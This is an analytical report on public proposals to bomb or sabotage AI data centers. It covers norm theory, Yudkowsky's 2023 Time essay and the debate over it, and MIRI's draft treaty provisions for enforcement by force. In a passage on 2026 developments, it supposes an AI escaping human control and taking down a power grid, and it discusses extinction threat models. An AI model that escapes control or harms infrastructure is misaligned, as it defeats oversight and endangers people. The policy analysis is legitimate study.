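# Public calls to strike or sabotage AI data centers and their effect on norms about force

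## How published writing could change when states use force

Since 2023, writers outside government have publicly argued that states should be ready to bomb or sabotage data centers where someone is training dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known example is a 2023 essay in Time magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, which called for an international ban on large training runs, enforced by air strike if necessary. A 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), holds that rival states will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage will deter such bids. In 2026 states began hitting data centers with drones and missiles in the Gulf and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but those wars had begun for other reasons. Critics of the writing about strikes and sabotage fear that it makes attacks easier to order, while its defenders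 hope that it makes reckless developers more careful. Whether it does either depends on how expectations about force form and change, which political scientists have studied for decades in other settings.

Frontier data centers, the sites big enough to train or run the most capable AI models of their day, are large and conspicuous targets. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks them, counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and run specialized AI chips. In November 2026 its list held 96, and the largest drew 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone, enough for a mid-sized city. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI tracks the sites using satellite images and public permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that the chips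 give off so much heat that a site needs massive chillers, which are hard to hide and which analysts can use to estimate its power. A government with its own satellites can presumably do at least as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), by Connor Martin, adds that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and cannot move, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labor to build. But a satellite image doesn't show whether a site is training a new model, serving existing ones to customers or hosting ordinary cloud services, so a state can locate a site much more easily than it can learn whether the site is dangerous.

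### Norms, thresholds and two kinds of strike

A norm is a shared expectation about what states or people ought not to do, and it gives them a reason not to do it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define it slightly more broadly, as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. They argue that norms differ from other rules because they involve moral judgment, so people who break them meet disapproval. For a government considering an attack, that disapproval may mean lost allies, sanctions or political trouble at home.

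The threshold for force is how grave a situation must be before a state treats an attack as acceptable. Norms raise this threshold, but so do military considerations, such as whether the attack would work and how the other side would respond. A published argument could therefore lower the threshold without changing the norm, by persuading a government that the danger is greater, or the target easier to attack, than it had thought.

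Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect more harm than gain. The other side has to know which conduct will bring the harm, believe that the threat is serious, and believe that they will be spared if they hold back. A strong norm against attacking data centers makes a threat to attack one harder to believe, so writing that weakens the norm may make both the threat more credible and an attack more likely.

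A state makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack. A preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, when no attack is imminent. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force between states but preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend that right to an imminent attack, but far fewer extend it to a threat that may arise years later. A strike on a data center to stop the training of a dangerous model would be preventive in almost any realistic case, since the model does not exist yet and its makers may not intend to attack anybody. A writer can try to present the strike as pre-emptive by describing the training itself as the imminent danger, but that description would have no legal effect unless governments accepted it.

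### How norms form and how they wear away

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the development of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and pressed for the treaty that made medical staff and the wounded neutral in war. Norm entrepreneurs need a platform, and much of their work is choosing what to call a practice. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

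The norm reaches a tipping point when enough governments adopt it, which seldom happens before about a third of all states have done so. Those states must also include the critical ones, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A cascade follows, in which governments adopt the norm even without pressure from their own citizens, because they want legitimacy, want to fit in, or want others to think well of them. Women's suffrage spread this way. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to adopt it, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Many norms never reach the last stage, internalization, in which people stop arguing about the norm, professions teach it to their recruits, and following it becomes almost automatic.

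An essay that calls for strikes on data centers can help build one norm while weakening another. Most writers who make such calls are norm entrepreneurs who want to establish that nobody should build a certain kind of AI, and they propose force as the penalty for doing so. That norm is still at the stage of persuasion, and its critical states would surely include the United States and China, since a ban without them would miss most frontier AI development. The older norm, which is nearly universal at least on paper, is that states should not attack one another except in self-defense.

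Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish two kinds of dispute over a norm. Disputes about application concern whether the norm covers a particular case and what it requires there. They are normal, since nobody who drafts a rule foresees every situation, and they often leave the norm clearer and stronger. Disputes about validity concern whether anyone should be bound by the norm at all, and a norm that faces them constantly tends to decay. In their examples, disputes over application helped strengthen the responsibility to protect civilians from mass atrocities, while the ban on whaling weakened as the argument moved from application to validity. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) supports the distinction but adds that disputes over application are harmless only as long as they do not become permanent.

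By this test, a call to bomb data centers need not do much damage, because its author can accept that states should not attack each other and argue for an exception, though exceptions have effects of their own. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and found that all had changed form or been replaced. They also regard the general norm against force as resilient, even where states often break it. If they are right, the likely harm from writing about AI is that an exception for data centers gains acceptance, while the norm itself could survive.

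Norms that restrain force are also vulnerable to public panic in democracies. *How Norms Die* (2014), by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, examines how American limits on torture and assassination broke down after 2001. Kutz argues that such limits hold best among fairly insulated professionals who expect to act consistently over many years. Public panic can override those professionals when politicians combine it with a claim that the public interest demands an exception. Few such claims could be stronger than the argument that an AI project may kill everyone on Earth. Kutz adds that these norms can revive, citing President Obama's 2009 order against cruel treatment of detainees.

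The political scientists Panke and Petersohn find that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, a precise norm in a changing environment is likely to disappear because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. Vague norms in stable environments survive. AI is certainly a changing environment. The rule against preventive attack is fairly precise at its core but vague at its edge, where lawyers argue over the word "imminent", so there is room to reinterpret it.

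None of this reliably measures how strong a norm is. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that assessments of a norm's strength vary widely with the method and often conflict. Specialists disagree even about the norm against using nuclear weapons, the most closely studied norm of all. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* traces how uses that some American officials once found plausible, such as tactical strikes in a limited war, became practically unthinkable. After Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats, experts disagreed about how the war had affected that norm. CISAC published *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*, while World Politics Review published *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo*. Confident claims about norms on attacking data centers therefore deserve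 some suspicion.

### Routes from the page to the decision

The simplest effect an essay can have is to make officials consider a strike on a data center, which they may never have thought of or may have thought too outlandish to raise in a meeting. This effect is probably small in wartime. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the line between commercial cloud computing and military operations has largely vanished, and an officer picking targets would know that without reading an essay. The new idea in this writing is to attack a data center in peacetime because of the AI itself.

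Leaders who want to strike for other reasons can also use published arguments as a justification. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's economy could say it was protecting humanity from unsafe AI. It might ignore the author's conditions, such as trying a treaty first and using force only as a last resort, and the author could not prevent this.

Published writing could also help establish a shared red line, a stated limit whose crossing is meant to bring a response. Rival governments can all read the same article, and their advisers can discuss it at conferences without committing anyone. Over time, each side might learn what the other would not tolerate, which is most of what deterrence requires. But a private author cannot order a strike, so a developer has little reason to fear crossing the limit until officials adopt it.

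A threat may also frighten the target into hiding or arming. In September 2026, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was quietly revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI project because of the Iran war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirates is still pursuing AI, but the project will be harder to hit, so a later threat against it will carry less weight. It took actual attacks and a threat that named the project to prompt this change, so the case is poor evidence that an essay alone could do so. Still, a state that expects a strike once its AI gets good enough has an obvious motive to work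 faster and in secret.

A call for force may also provoke a backlash. Readers who had never thought about the question may decide that bombing data centers is monstrous and say so, and governments may restate the rule. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that even an open violation can strengthen a norm if other states condemn it. They also cite a more pessimistic view from the political scientist Ryder McKeown, who wrote about torture. He argues that public challenge weakens a norm even if its defenders win the argument, because people do not discuss a norm they have internalized. On this view, a furious debate about air strikes would itself weaken the norm against them.

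### What would count as evidence

Commentary is the weakest evidence that published writing changes when states use force. It shows only that an idea is circulating, even when the commentator serves in the military. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, published at West Point in 2026, suggests that new data center hubs could change the scenarios that defense planners use. This is an opinion about planning, and planners may not have acted on it.

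Declaratory policy, what a government says publicly about when it would use force, carries more weight, because a government that ignores its own words loses credibility. Iran's security chief was speaking for a state when warning in October 2026 that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed. But governments sometimes bluff, so military planning, such as target lists, exercises, and budgets for the necessary weapons, is better evidence. It takes money and staff time and shows what a state is preparing to do. Most of it is secret, so a lack of visible plans is only weak evidence that none exist.

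States' own conduct matters most. Egypt Independent reported in August 2026 that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, and that such physical attacks were new that year. The attacks show that states do not regard data centers as off limits in war. But conduct reveals more about when states will use force than about whether they recognize a norm against it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm must be measured separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain, and they look for it in the justifications that states offer. When the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognized a norm against them. Signs of a similar norm for data centers would include an attacker making excuses for a strike and other governments judging whether to accept them.

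Even a strike that matched an essay's recommendation in every detail would not show that the essay caused it. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers three years after Yudkowsky's article in Time, and Fortune reported that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. Fars, an Iranian news agency, gave a military reason for the attacks, saying the centers might be supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Elisa Ewers, a Middle East specialist quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), read the attacks on civilian infrastructure as a way to make fighting Iran more damaging for its opponents. Ukraine hit three Russian data centers that October in retaliation for strikes on its own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Each of these motives is enough to explain an attack without an essay's influence.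 AI's growing value is also a likely common cause, since it leads more people to write about attacking the places that produce AI and gives more armies reasons to attack them. Both would increase together even if no general read the essays.

Scholars of norms usually study this kind of influence by process tracing, which means using documents and testimony to work out what led people to a decision. The most accessible sign here would be an official citing the essay or report in a speech, hearing or memo. The official may already have made the choice, but the citation would still show that the text was used to justify it. Borrowed wording is a subtler sign. If a defense ministry began to write of "rogue data centers", a phrase with a traceable origin, the influence would be fairly clear, whereas "critical infrastructure" could have come from anywhere. The best evidence would be a changed plan,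 provided that dated records showed the officials read the argument before revising the plan, and that no attack or intelligence report in between explained the revision equally well.

Deterrence is even harder to trace, because it succeeds when a company or ministry quietly drops an AI project or never starts one. Proof would require an internal record showing that fear of attack tipped the decision, and few organizations would want to publish one.

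## Yudkowsky's 2023 Time essay and the response to it

On March 29, 2023, Time published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and had been warning about them for some twenty years. The essay responded to an open letter from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time and had been released two weeks earlier. Business Insider counted 1,125 signers, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and there were more than 1,600 by the time Latin Times reported on the essay. Yudkowsky had not signed. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but that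 the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

### From extinction to airstrikes

The letter warned of AI that could compete with people. Yudkowsky was more worried about the next stage, AI smarter than people, and he expected that anyone who built it under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that developers do not know how to make an AI care about human beings, and that an AI that does not care about them would use the atoms in their bodies for something else. A clever enough AI that started inside a computer could still build things in the physical world by using laboratories that already make proteins to order for customers who email them a DNA sequence.

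Yudkowsky saw no prospect that anyone would learn to make superhuman AI safe in time. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought the safety problem could easily take half as long. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he expected that nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the safety research, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan. Many researchers privately shared his fears but kept working because they believed others would carry on if they quit. He concluded that people outside the industry had to stop all the laboratories at once.

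He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the existing large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. They would also track every GPU sold and quickly reach international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. If the United States acted first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

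This list ends with a call for force. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked governments to declare in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and asked allied nuclear powers to say openly that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

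If his premises are right, most of this follows. An AI that kills everyone would do so no matter which country built it, so a ban that leaves out one country may protect nobody. But the conclusion depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a strike lowers the chance of human extinction by *d* and raises the chance of a nuclear war by *r*, and that such a war would kill half of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves lives on average if *d* is more than half of *r*. A strike that adds 10 percentage points of nuclear war risk would therefore have to remove more than 5 points of extinction risk. Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain if development continues, would expect a well-aimed strike to remove far more than that. Someone who thinks the cluster has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would consider the same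 strike reckless, unless they also gave great weight to future generations.

The quantity *d* also depends on whether other sites are still training AI models. If a dozen are, destroying one site only delays the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts, and *d* is close to zero even on his view of the danger. He made much the same point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he argued that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, and that everyone would die slightly later. So his argument supports a strike only when a ban is already working nearly everywhere else, and nothing like that ban existed in 2023 or exists now.

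### What the airstrike clause covers

Yudkowsky asked governments to act, once they had agreed on a ban, against anyone who threatened to defeat it. The data centers that existed in 2023 were all to close under the ban, and he did not propose a strike on any of them.

Within those limits, the clause is broad. It applies when a country "is building a GPU cluster", with no minimum size, though the rest of the passage is about large clusters. Yudkowsky did not say who would judge the intelligence, and he mentioned no inspection, warning or sanction before an attack. He may have taken such steps for granted, since a government can be willing to strike and still try everything else first. He put diplomacy first in 2026, but readers in 2023 had to infer this.

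If construction were the trigger, the allies would not need to know what the data center was for, but harmless projects would become targets. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI safety, imagined Uganda building a cluster to look for a cure for a local disease, then facing bombs for breaking a treaty it had never signed. The critic also worried about false intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, governments convinced themselves that the country had weapons it did not have, and somebody could invent a GPU cluster in the same way.

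The Ugandan example also raises a legal problem. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, and Yudkowsky wanted the allies to use force against states that had not. He soon accepted this objection. In a note he wrote on March 31, included in the forum's copy of the Time essay, he agreed that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce that it would strike an outsider. He offered Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. A reader who commented under the forum's copy thought that Israel had been right to attack, but denied that this was a precedent, because the strike was unlawful and no treaty had authorized it. An agreement that did authorize such attacks would be new and, in this reader's view, incendiary.

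That reader had found an important difference between breaking the rule against attacking other states and writing an exception into it. When one state breaks the rule, the rest can still condemn it and the rule survives. If the great powers signed a treaty that allowed strikes on states outside it, they would create an exception, and other governments could ask for their own. Although Yudkowsky wrote that the allies should "preemptively" destroy the data center, the exception would be for preventive strikes, which are aimed at threats that are not yet imminent.

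Yudkowsky has defended the proposal ever since as a call for lawful force. He compares it to ordinary law, which also rests on force in the end. People who refuse to pay taxes go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. Most people do not call this violence, he argues, because they know the rules and can avoid the penalty by keeping them. The comparison holds up well in that a country could avoid an airstrike by not building the cluster. It is weaker because taxpayers live under a government with courts and, in a democracy, a vote, whereas a country outside the agreement would answer to foreign powers that both made the rule and judged whether it was broken.

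The United Nations Security Council could close some of that gap, because it can authorize force against a state even if that state has not agreed. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, including Russia, the outsider in Yudkowsky's 2023 example. A strike on a Russian data center therefore almost certainly could not be fully lawful, unless lawyers came to treat training an AI as an armed attack. Yudkowsky's 2026 example was North Korea, which has no veto, so a strike on a data center there could be fully lawful if the permanent members all feared superintelligence enough to agree.

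### Bombing, nuking and preferring nuclear war

People have summarized the essay in three main ways, and they differ a good deal in accuracy.

The mildest version is that Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centers. He objects that he never used those words, and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he accuses opponents of AI regulation of making up a quotation. The quotation is false, but as a paraphrase it describes the act correctly, since an airstrike on a building is a bombing. It leaves out who would do it and when. A reader could easily think he meant air raids on the data centers of 2023 or a man with a truck bomb, and he meant neither. A short and fair paraphrase would be that he wants states to bomb data centers that defy a worldwide ban.

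The second version comes from a VICE headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and almost anyone forced to choose would do the same, because some people would survive a nuclear war. But the headline replaced extinction with "developing advanced AI." Yudkowsky thinks developing advanced AI leads to extinction. Most readers don't share that belief, so they take the headline to mean that he prefers nuclear war to better software.

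In the article itself, VICE went further and said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching the technology. He had not written that, and the article quotes both of his key sentences in full. In his March 31 note, he explained the second sentence. He said that if the country with the rogue data center has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them, the allies should still destroy the site with conventional weapons and accept the risk that the country carries out its threat. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. That reading fits the original wording well, though he was asking the allies to accept a greater risk that someone else would break the taboo.

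The third version, that he called for nuclear strikes on data centers, is wrong about the essay but has persisted. The New Statesman (2025), writing about the book he published that year, remarked that there was "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". Careless reading may not be the only source of the error. In an interview before the essay, Yudkowsky had tried to describe a world that survives, and imagined the United States and China signing a treaty under which both would use nuclear weapons to uphold a worldwide ban. One reader quoted the interview in the comments under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and another posted Yudkowsky's response to being reminded of it. He said he had forgotten the remark and had been speaking off the cuff, and wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing".

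### Why he spelled it out

Several of Yudkowsky's allies wished he had left out the airstrike. They said he could have called for an international ban and left the enforcement implicit, as most people who propose treaties do. Yudkowsky had only a day to write the essay because Time wanted it while the open letter was still news, but he says he thought at the time that he was wording that part quite carefully. In 2026 he was still defending the decision to include it.

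Yudkowsky gives honesty as one reason for including enforcement. In a note of March 30 he cited George Orwell, who thought that governments win support for brutal policies by describing them vaguely. Yudkowsky wanted people who thought his treaty's drawbacks were too great to be able to see them and argue against it. He also expected that if he left enforcement out, the same critics would call him naive for overlooking it.

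His other reason is about deterrence. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster could kill everyone, and Russia starts to build one. Russia threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons and assumes that the threat will protect the cluster. The allies, who fear the cluster more than the missiles, bomb it anyway. A nuclear war could then begin because Russia misjudged how the allies would respond. If they had made their position plain years earlier, Russia might never have started building. Yudkowsky points out that this holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger, since the risk of war comes from what they believe and how they will act on it.

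Clear warnings can prevent wars, and governments publish red lines for this reason, but a warning works only if the other side believes it and is willing to give way. One of Yudkowsky's own historical examples shows the difficulty. In 2026 he cited a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he had read polite British warnings himself, without diplomats to explain them, and mistook their politeness for weakness. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* replied that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who persuaded him that Britain was bluffing. If so, plainer wording might not have helped much. A threat to risk nuclear war over a data center would be harder to believe than Britain's promise to defend Poland, at least until governments were visibly terrified of AI.

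The forum critic who had imagined the Ugandan cluster also imagined China's leader, Xi Jinping, giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and threatening to bomb Silicon Valley if it refused. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent, because Washington would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. It would probably speed up its AI work and hide its data centers. The critic acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because Yudkowsky imagined a coalition with a treaty, while this was one rival making a sudden demand. It is a good analogy, though, for a nuclear power that nothing else has persuaded to join the treaty. The critic added that governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty could also cut off an outsider's chips and internet access, or spend trillions on making AI safe. Yudkowsky could accept all of those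 and still ask what the allies should do if the measures failed.

### Officials and the press

The essay came up at a White House press briefing within a day. In the March 30 transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the open letter had called for. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had issued the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" under way in government. The reporter then said that an expert from MIRI had predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," the reporter went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process again. After a last question,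 about whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she called it all dramatic and moved on.

Nobody in that exchange mentioned airstrikes, a treaty or nuclear risk. People have since cited it as a sign of how widely the essay spread. It is a fair sign of how widely the prediction of extinction spread, but it doesn't show what the administration thought of using force, because nobody asked. When the White House next previewed the president's plans for AI, on April 4, it discussed companies' responsibility to make products safe before releasing them and a privacy law to protect children, which are policies for a consumer industry and fall far short of a worldwide ban.

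No government appears to have adopted, rejected, or otherwise responded to the airstrike clause. Officials had little reason to respond, because a denial would have given the idea more attention and there was no treaty to enforce. The essay therefore did not set off the kind of official backlash that can strengthen a norm. The people who called the proposal a grave breach of sovereignty were private individuals, mostly on internet forums.

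Press coverage gave the airstrike passage less prominence than the later dispute over it might suggest. Business Insider led with the demand to "shut it all down", and Latin Times put the death of everyone on Earth in its headline. Of the three, only VICE focused on war, and although it misread the essay, it also raised some serious objections. It argued that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other's territory would start a war, noting that the Pentagon had recently shot down a mere balloon from China. It considered it absurd to ask rival governments to stop thinking in terms of national interest. It also objected that Yudkowsky was weighing an imaginary danger, superintelligence, against the real danger of nuclear weapons.

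The point about war between the two powers is correct and applies fully if either stays out of the agreement, but Yudkowsky hoped both would join. The charge that the danger is imaginary has weakened since then. By 2026 Yudkowsky could point to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could argue that an AI that escaped human control might already be able to take down a power grid. A power grid failure is still far from human extinction, and a skeptic can reasonably say that airstrikes and nuclear risk need stronger grounds.

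### A treaty with teeth?

People who already worried about AI made the most careful arguments about the clause. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one of Yudkowsky's defenders described the proposal as an international treaty with teeth, and others objected to the phrase.

Critics mainly objected that a treaty's "teeth", or enforcement measures, apply only to its members. Yudkowsky wanted to attack any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed, and one reader said this could not count as enforcing a treaty. The same reader thought "with teeth" understated what might become a war. Others noted that even when a member cheats, states seldom use armed force and more often impose sanctions or stop meeting their own obligations under the treaty.

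Yudkowsky's defenders compared his proposal to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. They said nobody would be astonished if states eventually used force against a country that refused to join the treaty and then openly built such weapons. They thought force was unlikely to be used over AI, because once the major powers had agreed on a ban, a smaller country with a forbidden data center would face diplomacy and then sanctions, and would most likely shut the site down. In their view, Yudkowsky's proposal was not unusual for someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he was only being franker than most.

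Both sides had a point, because they were thinking of different countries. "A treaty with teeth" describes fairly well what would happen to a member that cheated, or to a small outsider that gave in under pressure, but not an attack on a nuclear power that had refused to join, a case Yudkowsky had explicitly said he meant to include. One defender mentioned that Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had not led to wars. Another reader answered that both times a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia, although it was then invading Ukraine.

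This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about the probability of doom. One reader granted that the plan made sense for somebody who put the chance above 99 percent, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 percent, as most experts did. Another accepted that Yudkowsky was being consistent but saw that as the problem, because people who know that their estimate is far above that of most experts should hesitate to act on it in drastic ways. Still, it seemed much less dangerous to this reader for Yudkowsky to advise governments, which would also hear from experts with lower estimates, than to take drastic action himself.

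### Whether the essay helped or hurt its cause

Some people who wanted AI development to slow down thought Yudkowsky had hurt their cause. One forum reader predicted that the plan would fail and that AI safety researchers would lose credibility and find it harder to work with people who took the problem seriously but still wanted to build useful AI. Later events give this view some support. Misquotations of the essay became a standard way of dismissing him, and New Statesman was still using one in 2025 as evidence that his new book hid his real opinions from ordinary readers. Yudkowsky complains that opponents of regulation keep bringing up the airstrike to avoid discussing whether superintelligence is dangerous.

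Others thought that Yudkowsky had widened the debate. Before 2023, few people outside a small circle had heard anyone argue seriously that AI might kill everyone, and now a reporter had raised the idea with the president's spokesperson. One forum member sent the essay to four friends who had no connection to AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everybody, but trusted the experts' concern enough to favor slowing down. The second thought the essay was overwrought and its argument skipped steps, but also wanted safeguards. The sample is very small, but neither of these two dismissed the subject because of one sentence about bombing. There is also a theory that extreme demands help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. If so, the essay may have helped the case for a six-month pause.

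The harm to Yudkowsky's standing was limited. Lawfare, a website on national security law and policy, reviewed his 2025 book at length and took its argument seriously, though it judged the central thesis unproven. The ridicule was also a limited measure of the airstrike clause's effect, because the reporters who laughed in March 2023 were laughing at the prediction of extinction. He would probably have met with some mockery even if he had never mentioned an airstrike.

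The essay's influence is very hard to separate from that of other events at the time. The open letter came out at the same time with far more famous names on it, GPT-4 was new, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT. Any of these could explain the public's new interest in AI risk.

Yudkowsky claims to have had only one small effect on politicians, and it was unrelated to force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalls that the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill people just as easily. They later added a provision to stop GPU exports to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have mattered.

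## Proposals to enforce an AI treaty by force

Yudkowsky's Time essay left most details of his treaty open. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, filled in some of them in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they want a legal ban on publishing research into more powerful AI and an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centers would enforce these rules worldwide. They still accept some risk of nuclear war, arguing that data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons.

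MIRI's governance researchers had been less blunt that May. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to halt frontier AI on demand, and their summary refers only to enforcing restrictions "if necessary". The legal text came with the book, whose website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law". In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article XII, on force, is nearly the same in both drafts and calls attacks and lesser forms of sabotage "Protective Actions".

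### Who may strike, and on what evidence

The drafts ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. In the November version, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their peak speed, would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

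Under Article XII, a member state may act on "credible evidence" that a member, a non-member or a private group is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, or is about to. Another article presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an attacker has to show only that a training run was too large, not that the resulting model would be dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted training compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Although this is reasonable for a ban, a limit that an existing and fairly harmless model exceeds is a poor basis for an airstrike.

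Force is meant to be a last resort, after trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A member that suspects another can demand an explanation, which is due within five days, and request an inspection, for which the suspected member must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling. But 10,000 H100s at half speed would pass the training limit in less than two and a half days. A nervous government could call almost any violation time-sensitive, even though passing the limit would not be a catastrophe in itself.

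The problem arises partly because the plan lets countries keep their existing chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke the agreement might then build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Governments would be much more reluctant to accept this stricter plan, but it would leave far more time for inspections and sanctions.

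The government that wants to strike decides for itself whether the conditions are met. It may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy them by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Afterward, an Executive Council reviews the action. If it finds the attack unjustified, it can call for sanctions or make the attacker give up AI hardware.

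The drafts differ most in who sits on that council. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides by majority without a veto. In the November version, it starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree, so either could block a finding against its own airstrike or an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly. But the arrangement also removes the main check on the two countries best able to carry out a strike.

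### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A treaty that announced airstrikes on states that had not joined could therefore break the rule even if no strike took place. The Charter has two exceptions, self-defense under Article 51 and action authorized by the Security Council.

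MIRI's drafts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state and that self-defense may therefore require "pre-emptive actions". Most such actions would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, like the airstrike in the Time essay. Weise (2010) examined the closest parallel, attacks on illegal nuclear facilities, and concluded that self-defense as currently interpreted does not permit them, although Weise wanted the doctrine changed to allow more. The Security Council had likewise condemned Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter, in a resolution quoted in *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*.

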